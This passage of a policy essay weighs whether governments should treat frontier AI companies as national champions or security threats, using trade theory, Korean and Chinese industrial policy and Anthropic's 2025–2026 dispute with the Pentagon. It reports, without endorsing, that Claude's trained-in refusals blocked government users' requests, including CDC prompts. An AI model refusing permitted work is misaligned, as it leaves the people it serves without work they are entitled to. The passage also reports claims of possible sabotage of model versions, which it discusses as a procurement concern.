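# Should governments treat frontier AI companies as national champions or as national security threats?

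## What the two labels mean and how one company can carry both

A frontier AI company trains general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are American examples; Mistral is French and DeepSeek Chinese. Their models write software, analyse documents and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision, and those skills are as useful to armies, spies and criminals as to offices. Governments therefore take more interest in these companies than in most software firms. They buy the companies' products, promote them abroad, and help the companies find electricity and land. They also test the models and limit who may use them, and in one case the US government ordered every federal agency to stop doing business with a frontier AI company.

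People usually call a company a "national champion" or a "national security threat" based on how a government treats it. Both terms are older than the AI industry, and people use both loosely.

### Frontier company, champion, threat

The frontier moves, which makes it hard to define in law. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), applies the term to companies that "lead development of the most advanced AI models", a fair description but one without a clear cutoff. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, counted seven frontier models in May 2026, each from a different company, five of them American. Legislators wanted a measurable threshold and chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's strictest duties begin at 10²⁵ operations, while the laws of California and New York begin at 10²⁶,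 ten times higher. By June 2025, at least 30 models had crossed the European threshold but only a handful had crossed the American one, so a company can face the EU's strictest duties without being covered by the state laws.

As applied to AI, a national champion is a company that a government favours over rivals because it expects the company's success to serve the nation. Maincent and Navarro (2006), two economists at the European Commission, complained in *A Policy for Industrial Champions* that none of the term's advocates had defined it clearly. Some meant large companies, some meant successful companies of any size, and some meant companies in sectors they thought strategic. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London that is critical of the idea, describes a bargain in which the company promotes its home government's political interests and gets favourable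 policies in return.

A company that grows large by selling things people want, without government help, is not a national champion on the definition above. According to the OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009), the European Commission has no objection in principle to "national champions" that earn their position in open competition, but here those are simply successful firms. A tax cut for all businesses, or public money for research that anyone may use, is industrial policy, meaning government action to change which industries or companies grow, but it doesn't create a champion because it favours no company in particular. In AI, governments often favour a group of home companies over their foreign rivals, so a country can have several champions at once.

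A military that buys from a defence contractor may not much care whether that company or a competitor prospers, as long as someone delivers. A government begins to treat a supplier as a national champion when it awards contracts partly to strengthen that supplier. The Pentagon's awards to four AI companies in July 2025 are a borderline case, because its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) wanted both to obtain the companies' technology and to make them better able to meet national security needs.

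A state-owned company differs again, because the government holds the shares and can choose the managers. A background note in the OECD volume, by the economists David Spector, Antoine Chapsal and Laurent Eymard, gives examples of both state-owned and private champions. Britain bought its fourteen largest steelmakers in 1967 and merged them into one public corporation. South Korea subsidised Hyundai, a private conglomerate, and sometimes shielded it from foreign competition. Brazil founded the aircraft maker Embraer as a state company in 1969, supported it with subsidies and preferential purchasing, and privatised it in 1994, so a champion can be state-owned for only part of its history.

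A threat designation is a formal government decision that a company endangers national security, with legal consequences for the company or its customers. The version at issue in the United States is "supply chain risk", a ground in procurement law for excluding a supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), one of the relevant statutes defines it as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. The scope of this definition is disputed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association, argues that a September 2026 appeals ruling stretched the definition and left contractors unsure what counts.

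Both labels depend on who applies them. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, is the standard example of a national champion in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Compete Against the New Breed of National Champions* and of a threat in American procurement law.

### Two scales

A government can treat the same company as both a champion and a threat, because it can support a company in some ways while restricting it in others. The United States, for example, pays chipmakers to build factories at home and, as a condition, forbids them to expand advanced chip capacity in China for ten years, as the IMF's *Industrial Policy and the Growth Strategy Trilemma* describes. On a single scale from champion to threat, the help and the prohibition would cancel out, and the chipmaker would look the same as a company the government neither helps nor restricts.

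Two separate scales describe the situation better. One measures promotion, from no special help to heavy favour, and the other measures restriction, from the ordinary law that binds every business to an outright ban. A government can move a company along one scale without moving it along the other, so there are four combinations of high and low.

| Promoted? | Restricted? | Example |
|---|---|---|
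| Yes | No | Hyundai during its rise, as the OECD note describes it: subsidies and some shelter from foreign rivals |
| Yes | Yes | A chipmaker that takes American subsidies and accepts the ten-year limit on expansion in China |
| No | Yes | Huawei in the United States, where federal contractors may not use certain of its equipment |
| No | No | A start-up that builds apps on other companies' models and sells nothing to the state |

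A frontier company will struggle to stay in the last row for long, because European, Californian and New York laws all impose duties tied to training runs above a certain size.

### The instruments of promotion

Contracts are the most direct form of government support. They give a company revenue, experience with a demanding customer and a reference for future sales. The Pentagon's July 2025 awards were capped at $200 million each, with no guarantee that it would spend that much. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype agreement. Security clearances can matter as much as the money, because a company without one cannot support classified projects. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months of vetting.

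A subsidy covers part of a company's costs through grants, tax relief or cheap credit. An equity stake makes the state a part-owner. The US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. In *The Big AI State*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society, Chen (2026) counts such stakes as one of the three main ways the Trump administration coordinates the AI market. The other two are reducing the financial risk of building data centres and power supply, and opening foreign markets.

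A data centre needs land, a grid connection and often an environmental review, and a government can speed up construction by shortening the queue or waiving a step. Just Security found that AI companies asked Washington in 2025 for faster permitting and partial exemptions from the National Environmental Policy Act, the federal law that requires environmental reviews. The same year, Anthropic proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for AI by 2027.

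In export promotion, diplomats and trade officials help a company sell abroad. The American programme aims to sell chips, computing infrastructure and models together as an "AI stack".

A government can protect a company from foreign takeover by blocking a bid or by arranging a domestic merger to prevent one. France merged the energy companies GDF and Suez to fend off an Italian bidder. In March 2018 the United States blocked a proposed merger between the chipmakers Broadcom and Qualcomm, reasoning that the deal would leave Huawei dominant in 5G mobile networks.

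### The instruments of restriction

Exclusion from procurement stops a company from selling to the state or to the state's suppliers. Under the statute quoted above, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the defence secretary may exclude a supplier from sensitive military information systems. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 also allows exclusion, and it created an interagency council that can recommend exclusion orders across the executive branch. The "Huawei ban" in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 is much wider, forbidding federal contractors to use the listed equipment even in their private business. *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*,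 a client note from the law firm Venable, compares the ban with Anthropic's case and stresses that Congress wrote the ban's wider reach into the statute.

An export control requires a government licence before a product or technology goes to foreign countries or people. It can also apply within the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in its California office, the law treats that as a "deemed export".

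Investment screening lets officials review a foreign purchase of all or part of a domestic company, then attach conditions or refuse it. Restricting the buyer can also protect the company from takeover. The Qualcomm decision restricted Broadcom and protected Qualcomm, though Qualcomm's shareholders lost a bidder and may not have seen this as protection.

Under mandatory testing, a company can release a model only after the government, or someone it approves, has examined it. The United States has not yet required this. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review, which Fortune (2026) described as giving the government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before launch. The review may not be fully voluntary in practice. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that several executives now believe officials expect early access.

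A ban, finally, forbids a product or a supplier altogether, either to government users or to everyone.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 fits neither list comfortably. It gives the American president powers over private industry for national defence, including a power to compel supply. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon (which now also calls itself the Department of War), gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the act, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply the models without restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records this account of the meeting as undisputed.

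### Anthropic from July 2025 to November 2026

Anthropic makes the Claude models. In little more than a year it moved up and down both scales, sometimes within the same week.

- **14 July 2025:** The Pentagon awards Anthropic its agreement worth up to $200 million, alongside equal awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- **August 2025:** Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, announce a deal to supply Claude to all three branches of government.
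- **27 February 2026:** Anthropic declines to drop its contractual limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which it considers unsafe uses of its models; the Pentagon insists on every lawful use and says no supplier may hold a veto over military operations. President Trump orders all agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announces the supply chain designation.
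- **4 March 2026:** Anthropic receives two designation letters, one under each procurement law, which it challenges in two different courts, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's summary.
- **March and April 2026:** A judge in California temporarily blocks the designation and the president's order on 26 March, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the other designation. Nine days later, senior White House officials discuss collaboration with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills.
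- **June 2026:** The government directs Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, a temporary restriction that Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, sets against the same administration's campaign to export American AI.
- **27 August to 25 September 2026:** The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims. In early September the commerce secretary says "we trust Anthropic", and a day later a senior Pentagon official replies that the company is still a designated risk, as the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reported. The Washington court then upholds the second designation.
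- **13 October 2026:** Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as still open in November.

### Four positions

People draw very different lessons from a record like this one. Supporters of national champions want governments to back their home AI companies, because they expect the leading country to gain wealth and military strength that others will have to buy or do without. Those who see the companies chiefly as security threats want the state to restrict any company whose models could do grave harm or whose conduct could leave the armed forces exposed, however badly this affects the company. A third camp, which broadly includes Pyzyk (2026) in *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI*, wants common standards for every AI company and an end to using government contracts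 to pressure one of them. Advocates of public ownership or state control think technology this important should not be left to private owners alone. A mild form of their idea, government equity stakes in AI companies, was under discussion in Washington by June 2026, though eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reported no decision.

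## The case for backing home AI companies as national champions

Supporters of national champions usually argue that countries that lead in AI will be richer and better armed than the rest, and that an early lead is likely to last because size is an advantage in AI. They also argue that rival governments already help their own companies. They conclude that a government should back its home companies while those companies are ahead, because without that support the country may lose a lead it cannot regain.

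### From AI leadership to home companies

Nearly everyone in Washington agrees that AI will shape national power. The National Security Commission on AI, a bipartisan advisory body, warned in 2021 that the United States would probably lose its lead to China within a decade unless it acted. Sitaraman and Pascal argue against the champions policy in their 2024 paper, *The National Security Case for Public AI*, but they accept that the stakes are this high and point out that armies have already used AI in Ukraine and Gaza.

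People disagree more about the economic stakes. According to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, some leaders of frontier companies expect growth of 10 to 20% a year. Economists tend to expect less, because chips and data centres take time to build and businesses are slow to adopt new tools.

Even if AI matters as much as the commission thought, a country might not need an AI company of its own. The commission expected the advantage to go to whoever first turned AI into working applications, and a country can do that with models it buys. The risk is that the supplier cuts off access. In June 2026, for example, the US government directed Anthropic to deny foreign users access to two of its models. One reason to back a home company is to protect against such a cutoff, and that reason is more pressing for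 a country with one frontier company, or none, than for the United States, which has several.

Spending figures support the claim about size. Few companies can pay for the computing power that a frontier model needs, and a company with a popular model earns revenue to train the next one. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, put American private investment in AI at $109.1 billion in 2024, almost 12 times the Chinese figure. It projected that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would spend up to $320 billion in 2025. The United States also housed about three quarters of the world's computing power.

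Spending on that scale has not driven Chinese companies out. In May 2026, CNAS was still warning about the consequences of ceding the market for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to Chinese competitors. The true gap in spending is large but smaller than twelvefold, because the comparison of private investment leaves out Chinese state money.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put the case more starkly in a *Washington Post* article of July 2024. He described a choice between an AI future led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one, and wrote: "There is no third option". According to Sitaraman and Pascal, the industry's side argues more broadly that America must depend on its leading companies to stay ahead, and that anything that restrains them, such as regulation or antitrust enforcement, will let China win the race. They say this side welcomes public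 research money, as long as companies can eventually commercialise the results.

This version is mainly an argument for less government interference, not for subsidies. The economic theory of national champions doesn't directly support it, because that theory concerns subsidies and trade protection. The companies would also profit if governments accepted the argument. That doesn't make it wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

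### Boeing, Airbus and a subsidy of 10

In the early 1980s, the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer worked out how a government could raise its country's income at a foreign rival's expense by helping a home company. Krugman (1987), in *Is Free Trade Passé?*, illustrated their idea with a simple example about aircraft.

Suppose Boeing and Airbus could each build a new 150-seat aircraft, but the world market has room for only one profitable maker. Both would sell all their aircraft to third countries, so a country's gain is its company's profit minus any subsidy. Profit here means earnings above the normal return on capital.

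| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing builds** | Boeing −5, Airbus −5 | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 |
| **Boeing stays out** | Boeing 0, Airbus 100 | Boeing 0, Airbus 0 |

If Boeing has a head start and commits to building, Airbus would lose 5 by following, so it stays out. America gains 100 and Europe gains nothing.

Now suppose that before Boeing commits, European governments promise Airbus 10 if it builds, whatever Boeing does. Airbus would earn 5 in competition with Boeing (−5 + 10) and 110 alone, so it will build in either case. Boeing knows this, and withdraws because it would rather earn nothing than lose 5. Airbus earns 110, including 10 from taxpayers, so Europe is 100 better off.

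The subsidy only has to exceed the 5 that Airbus would otherwise lose, so 6 would have worked as well as 10. Europe gains only if Boeing exits. If Boeing stays, Airbus loses 5 in the market and the subsidy just moves money from European taxpayers to Airbus, so Europe as a whole loses 5 however large the subsidy is.

Boeing might stay for at least two reasons. First, America might retaliate, a possibility that Bishop (2009) lists among the criticisms of the theory in *Controversies in Trade Policy*, a set of slides for a trade textbook. If America also promises Boeing 10, both companies build, each earns 5, and each country has paid 10 for a profit of 5. Second, European officials may have misjudged the payoffs. In a version from another textbook, Macmillan's *High-Technology Export Subsidies*, Boeing has lower costs and would make 5 even in competition with Airbus, so it stays when a European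 subsidy of 25 brings Airbus into the market.

| Situation | Who builds | Europe's net gain | America's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy, Boeing commits first | Boeing | 0 | 100 |
| Europe alone pays 10 | Airbus | 110 − 10 = 100 | 0 |
| Both governments pay 10 | Both | 5 − 10 = −5 | 5 − 10 = −5 |
| Europe pays 25, Boeing has lower costs | Both | 20 − 25 = −5 | 5 |

These numbers weaken the argument that a government must help its companies because rivals help theirs. Suppose America has already firmly promised Boeing a subsidy of 10, so Boeing will build no matter what Europe does. Europe loses 5 if it matches the subsidy and nothing if it stays out, so on profits alone, a rival's firm commitment is a reason not to compete.

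Matching the subsidy makes sense only if home production has value beyond profit. If Europe values having its own aircraft maker at 20, because it fears depending on a foreign one, then matching is worth 15 and staying out is worth 0. The case for AI champions depends heavily on this kind of value. Officials would have to justify the figure of 20 on security grounds, because it doesn't come from the trade model.

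Backing home companies can also cost more when many governments do it. Krugman cites European telecommunications equipment, where each country favored home suppliers in its purchases and tried to be largely self-sufficient. As a result, no country achieved the low costs that would have come from supplying the whole European market.

### How well AI fits the model

In *Strategic Trade Policy*, a survey of the research that followed his work with Spencer, Brander (1995) explained that the argument for subsidies requires an industry with so few companies that each one's profits depend on what the others do, and a government that can commit to its policy before the companies make their decisions. He also warned that people in politics use "strategic" to mean "military" or just "important". An industry can be strategic in either sense without offering any profits for a subsidy to capture.

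AI has few companies at the frontier and enormous fixed costs, but the market seems to have room for more than one company. The previous section's count of frontier models from May 2026 included seven companies, five of them American. If a government subsidises five companies that compete with one another, much of the money may reach their customers as lower prices, including customers abroad. Krugman reports that the economist Avinash Dixit asks "Where's the rent?" in such cases.

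The main rival is also unlikely to withdraw. The Chinese government wants its own AI companies for security reasons, so it has reason to support them through losses that would have persuaded Boeing to give up. American support could still win customers in third countries, but a company gets the payoff of 100 in the table only if it has the market to itself.

The payoffs are hard to estimate too. CNAS found in May 2026 that chipmakers were already earning substantial revenues from AI, but it was still unclear how models and applications would become profitable. Cheap models that are merely good enough might take a large share of the market. Even the choice between subsidizing and taxing exports can depend on how companies compete. Krugman cites work by Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman in which a subsidy is best if two companies compete by choosing how much to produce, and a tax is best if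 they compete on price. AI companies do both, building capacity years ahead and then cutting prices.

A subsidy also has to be a credible commitment. Brander notes that once a subsidy has changed a rival's decision, the government would like to withdraw the subsidy, and a rival that expects this will ignore the promise. American support for individual AI companies has not looked very firm. Anthropic received its Pentagon award in July 2025, and seven months later the president told every agency to stop using its products. A foreign competitor would have little reason to expect Washington's backing for any one company to last.

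A separate economic argument fits AI better. Companies left to themselves do too little research, because others can use the resulting knowledge without paying. A government can improve on this by funding some of the research. Krugman points out that a country keeps the benefit only if the knowledge stays there, and that companies routinely take apart foreign products to learn from them. Knowledge that spreads by personal contact travels less easily, which helps explain Silicon Valley. This is a good argument for supporting AI research and for keeping researchers close together. But the government doesn't have to choose a company to do this, and Bishop notes that the United States already supports research in every industry through the tax code.

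When a government promotes an industry, it draws resources away from other uses. Expanding data centres compete with factories and households for electricity, and AI companies compete with other employers for engineers. A full account of a national champion's success would subtract what those factories, households and employers lost.

### What the United States has done since 2025

Washington has helped the industry more with permits, land, diplomacy and promises of lighter regulation than with cash. Within days of his second inauguration in January 2025, President Trump signed an order on "removing barriers" to American AI leadership. The same month he hosted the announcement of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, which Egan and colleagues expect to bring $500 billion of investment over four years. Most of the money is private. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit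 that too much restriction would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 turned this attitude into a programme that gave the private sector the central role and listed measures to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and sell American AI abroad. It also included some preparation for AI's risks, though Egan and colleagues judged it a high-level blueprint that did not specify who would carry out the work or under what authority.

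Trump signed an export order on the day the plan came out. The order required the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign buyers, from chips and data centres to models, security and applications. Packages that officials select can receive diplomatic help and federal finance, such as loans and loan guarantees. This measure comes closest of all the American ones to choosing champions, because officials decide which groups to support.

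In a companion order, Trump directed agencies to shorten environmental reviews and open suitable federal land for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. The Energy Department then named four of its own sites for data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. AI companies had asked for much of this earlier in the year.

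The administration has had more trouble with state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, so the outcome depends on the courts and Congress.

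Supporters of federal override of state AI laws say that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. They may be right, but a state law generally also binds foreign companies that sell in the state, so removing it lowers costs for Mistral and DeepSeek as well as for OpenAI. Whatever its merits as deregulation, federal override is a weak way to favour home companies over foreign rivals.

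Krugman had doubts about the politics of all such policies. A subsidy or an exemption greatly benefits a few companies while spreading the cost thinly across everyone else, so the beneficiaries lobby harder than the losers. He wrote that American policy on sugar and lumber gave little reason to trust officials to apply a delicate economic theory objectively. Lobbyists for AI companies have an especially useful argument, because they can present almost any request as a way to help beat China.

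However, the people who lose out from support for AI companies are putting up more resistance than those who lose out from sugar policy. CNAS describes state and local governments fighting new data centres, and cites a poll in which 57% of Americans thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. This resistance limits how much a friendly administration can do for AI companies.

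### What happened in earlier industries

South Korea offers the best evidence for supporters of national champions. In 1973 its government began building up six industries for security reasons: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. President Nixon had announced that America's Asian allies should no longer count on its direct military support, North Korea was arming, and the South had no arms industry. Foreign lenders were sceptical. The World Bank had helped block an integrated steel mill in 1969, concluding that Korea had no comparative advantage in steel. The government went ahead with subsidised loans, at interest rates averaging about 5 percentage points below the benchmark.

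In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, Lane (2025) compared the targeted industries with other Korean manufacturing industries in each year from 1967 to 1986. He used the two groups' earlier paths to estimate what would have happened without the drive. The targeted industries increased their output by over 100% more than the others, and their labour productivity rose over 15% more. Industries that bought their products also grew. Some of the export gains appeared only after the government ended the drive in 1979, so an evaluation after five years would have missed them.

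Lane did not measure what the drive cost or whether it left Korea as a whole better off. Kim, Lee and Shin (2021), in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*, also found rapid growth in the targeted industries and regions, but no faster growth in total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Too much labour and capital went to the wrong plants. Lee (2023), in *Industrial Policy*, a short article on the same research, blamed the chaebol, large family-run Korean conglomerates that used profitable businesses to prop up others. He advised Washington to avoid preferential support for "mega-firms".

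The two studies can be reconciled. Korea got the industries it wanted, which gave it a base for making weapons, but it used its resources less well than it could have. That may be a worthwhile trade-off for a government that fears invasion. The growth also lasted. *South Korea's Industrial Policy*, an NBER research summary, reports that annual sales growth between 1982 and 2009 was 8.6% higher at a company with an average credit subsidy than at a comparable company without one.

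Chinese manufacturers tended to be more productive when the government spread its support across their industry than when it concentrated support on one firm. Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Industrial Policy and Competition*, followed medium and large manufacturers from 1998 to 2007, using over a million observations of mostly private domestic firms. For each firm, they calculated how evenly the government had spread subsidies among the other firms in its industry, excluding the firm's own subsidy because officials might favour firms that were already doing well. An even spread was associated with productivity 3.9 percentage points higher than complete concentration on one firm. The differences were larger for tax breaks (about 10 points) and cheap loans (about 8).

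Their explanation is that companies innovate to get ahead of others in the same market, and that broad support leads more of them to compete in this way. In their model, a tax break for a single company does not change this competition. They also expected support to work better in industries that were already competitive, but the evidence for this was weaker, and in their baseline estimates for subsidies the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

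Later Chinese subsidies seem to have done worse. *Some doubts about Chinese industrial policy* (2023), a Marginal Revolution blog post, quotes Lee Branstetter and co-authors' study of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2007 to 2018. Less productive companies tended to receive more in subsidies, and the subsidies appeared to slow productivity growth afterwards.

China's shipbuilding drive is the closest of these cases to a deliberate attempt at world leadership. At the start of the century, Chinese yards built under 10% of the world's ships. The government named shipbuilding a strategic industry in its plan for 2006 to 2010, and within a few years China was the largest producer. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) estimates what the government's support cost and achieved. Because China does not publish its subsidies, the paper infers them from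 changes in the yards' costs and from comparisons with other countries. It then simulates the world industry with and without the support.

China's support for its shipyards came to an estimated $91 billion. It raised investment by 140% and China's share of the world market by over 40%, with 70% of the expansion coming at the expense of Japan and South Korea. But the yards' extra lifetime profits came to only 18% of what the government spent. Over two thirds of the money helped new yards open, for instance with cheap land, and this attracted small, inefficient builders that later stood idle.

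After the financial crisis, the government stopped new entry and drew up a "White List" of yards to support, partly to create national champions. Returns improved because money no longer went to every yard. The study therefore gives some support to the case for champions, since choosing good companies worked better than subsidising all of them. But it also shows that officials may choose badly, as they favoured state-owned yards over the most efficient ones. It does not support the Boeing and Airbus argument, because the world had too many shipyards for any of them to earn large excess profits.

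Profit may be the wrong test. Barwick and colleagues calculate that the additional ships cut freight rates by 6% and raised China's trade by about $144 billion a year, though they do not estimate how much of that was a gain in welfare. They also find that state yards that built commercial ships increased their production of military ones severalfold. Their data on military ships are thin, but a Chinese defence planner might think that increase justified the $91 billion.

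### What does not carry over to AI

Korea and China were catching up. Korean planners borrowed parts of their drive from a 1958 Japanese plan, and Chinese yards were learning to build ships that others already built well. A country at the frontier of AI has no such example to copy. Nobody knows whether the best models in five years will need ever larger data centres, or whether open-weight models will take most of the business. If officials direct land, power and export finance to today's leading companies, they are also betting on how those companies build AI. An export package that ties chips, data centres and models together makes the bet larger. The Chinese evidence for spreading support is therefore more useful here than the Korean evidence for a big push.

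Money is also less scarce today than it was for Korean manufacturers in 1973. They needed loans that foreign lenders would not make, so state credit let them build what they otherwise could not. America's largest technology companies can raise hundreds of billions of dollars on their own, so an extra subsidy would probably pay for things they already intended to do. Permits and grid connections are different because a company cannot simply buy them, which is a point in favour of the American approach.

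Timing is harder to judge. Korea's export gains took a decade to appear in full. If the lead in AI will be decided within a few years, as many supporters of champions believe, Korean-style industrial policy may work too slowly to affect it. If the lead takes longer to settle, governments have more time to test which kinds of support help, and less reason to hurry.

Barwick and colleagues note that East Asian governments often made support depend on performance, while Latin American governments had poorer results and no means of dropping companies that failed. This lesson seems to apply to AI, and American officials could follow it by withdrawing export finance from any group of companies that fails to win foreign customers.

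### When the champion is too strong

Sitaraman and Pascal argue that if the policy works and one or two companies come to dominate, the country would be less secure. They object to champions that face no rules on market power, which they expect to innovate less and hold back smaller rivals. Their evidence comes largely from lawsuits against Google and Amazon over older businesses. Five American companies are at the frontier of AI, so the prediction has not yet been properly tested there.

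Their argument about dependence is more convincing. A government with a single supplier pays more and has no alternative when the supplier fails or refuses. They cite Elon Musk, who acknowledged withholding his Starlink satellite service to prevent a Ukrainian attack. In 2024 they warned that a contractor might one day withhold a critical product over a policy disagreement.

The Pentagon and Anthropic had a roughly similar dispute in February 2026 over the company's limits on how the government could use its models. The department could consider doing without Anthropic partly because it had signed similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI seven months earlier. If it had relied on a single champion, it would have had to accept the company's limits, compel the company to drop them or go without its models.

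Supporters can answer that the United States is promoting a group of companies, so this danger is remote. That is a fair reply for models, but a weaker one for the chips and cloud services that models run on. Sitaraman and Pascal describe the markets for AI chips and for the machines that make them as monopolies or close to it, and add that only a few companies worldwide can afford to build cloud infrastructure at scale. Five model companies that buy from the same few suppliers offer less independence than five with separate suppliers would, and public help for data centres sends more business to those few suppliers.

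More competition would create security problems too. According to CNAS, having many suppliers would make it harder for officials to control who gets access to powerful models, and harder for companies to agree on safety practices. CNAS also warns that a company could become "too big to fail", leaving the government less able to protect national security. It recommends that the government define in advance how much concentration it will accept at each level of the industry. Officials would then know when to stop helping a company that had grown too large.

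## The case for treating AI companies as security threats

A government can have good reason to fear an AI company even when that company is far from dominating its market. The company might refuse the armed forces something they need. Its models might help criminals, or do things that nobody at the company intended. A foreign government might steal the models and use them. Politicians often call all of these threats, but they depend on different facts, and a measure that reduces one can do nothing about another or make it worse.

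### A supplier with a veto

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic produced the fullest version of the argument about unreliable suppliers. According to this argument, armed forces are coming to depend on models that only a few companies can make, so a company that forbids some lawful uses of its model, or can switch it off, has a say in what the forces do. The argument holds that in a democracy only officials who answer to voters should have that say.

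In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. At the meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Three days later he publicly accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

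Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote in a memo of 2 March that the company could try to disable its model or change the model's behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He later said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. He also pointed to a conversation in which an Anthropic executive, speaking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

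Anthropic gives a different account. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said on 26 February that military decisions belong to the government and that the company had never objected to any particular operation. He had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection in the case Michael later cited. Anthropic's rules for Pentagon users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Amodei defended the two remaining prohibitions by arguing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law was not written for AI's surveillance capabilities.

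The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal. O'Neill (2026) argued in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that a company cannot present itself as indispensable to the country's future and then decide when the country may use its technology in its own defence. In her words, "operational control can't rest with a private permission structure".

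Her colleague Thayer made the point more carefully after the California ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects when it becomes part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". In his view, a supplier that can withhold access or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. This argument is easier to defend than Michael's because it doesn't require evidence that anyone at Anthropic meant harm. It is also very broad, since almost every software company attaches conditions to its product.

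How much of a veto Anthropic had depends on how it could have exercised it. A remote off switch would be the most alarming means, but the evidence that one existed is weak. According to the district court, nobody disputed that Anthropic's role on Pentagon systems ends once it has handed over the model. It cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, it has to supply a whole new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. By late March, Michael had dropped the claim about interference during an operation and was warning instead about sabotaged new versions.

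A contractual limit has some force, but not much. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Pentagon, so the policy worked only as far as officials chose to follow it.

Refusals that a company trains into the model itself are a better reason for concern. The appeals court in Washington noted that such restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for instance, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the CDC and its partners to fix the problem. A unit in combat may not be able to wait for such a fix, as a public-health agency usually can.

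The obvious objection is that a buyer who dislikes a seller's terms can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one. In *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Hwang and Roland (2026) also argue in Anthropic's favor that Congress defined supply chain risk in technical, operational terms. The two courts disagreed on whether the government had shown such a risk, but they applied different statutes.

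The Pentagon replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of products its contractors supply. The district court was not persuaded, because Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and existing regulations seemed to cover risky subcontractors.

The time needed to replace a supplier is a more serious problem for the objection. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so some would still be relying for up to six months on a company that Hegseth had just declared a risk. A competitor's model may also be worse. Within weeks of the designation, the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly deploying Anthropic's Mythos, which suggests that some officials did not think an alternative would do as well.

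So the objection holds when good substitutes exist, as they largely did in February 2026. Without them, the Pentagon has a real problem, but it can address it without declaring any company a threat. It can keep several suppliers, and it can settle the terms and test for refusals before a model goes into a weapons system.

### Models that endanger the public

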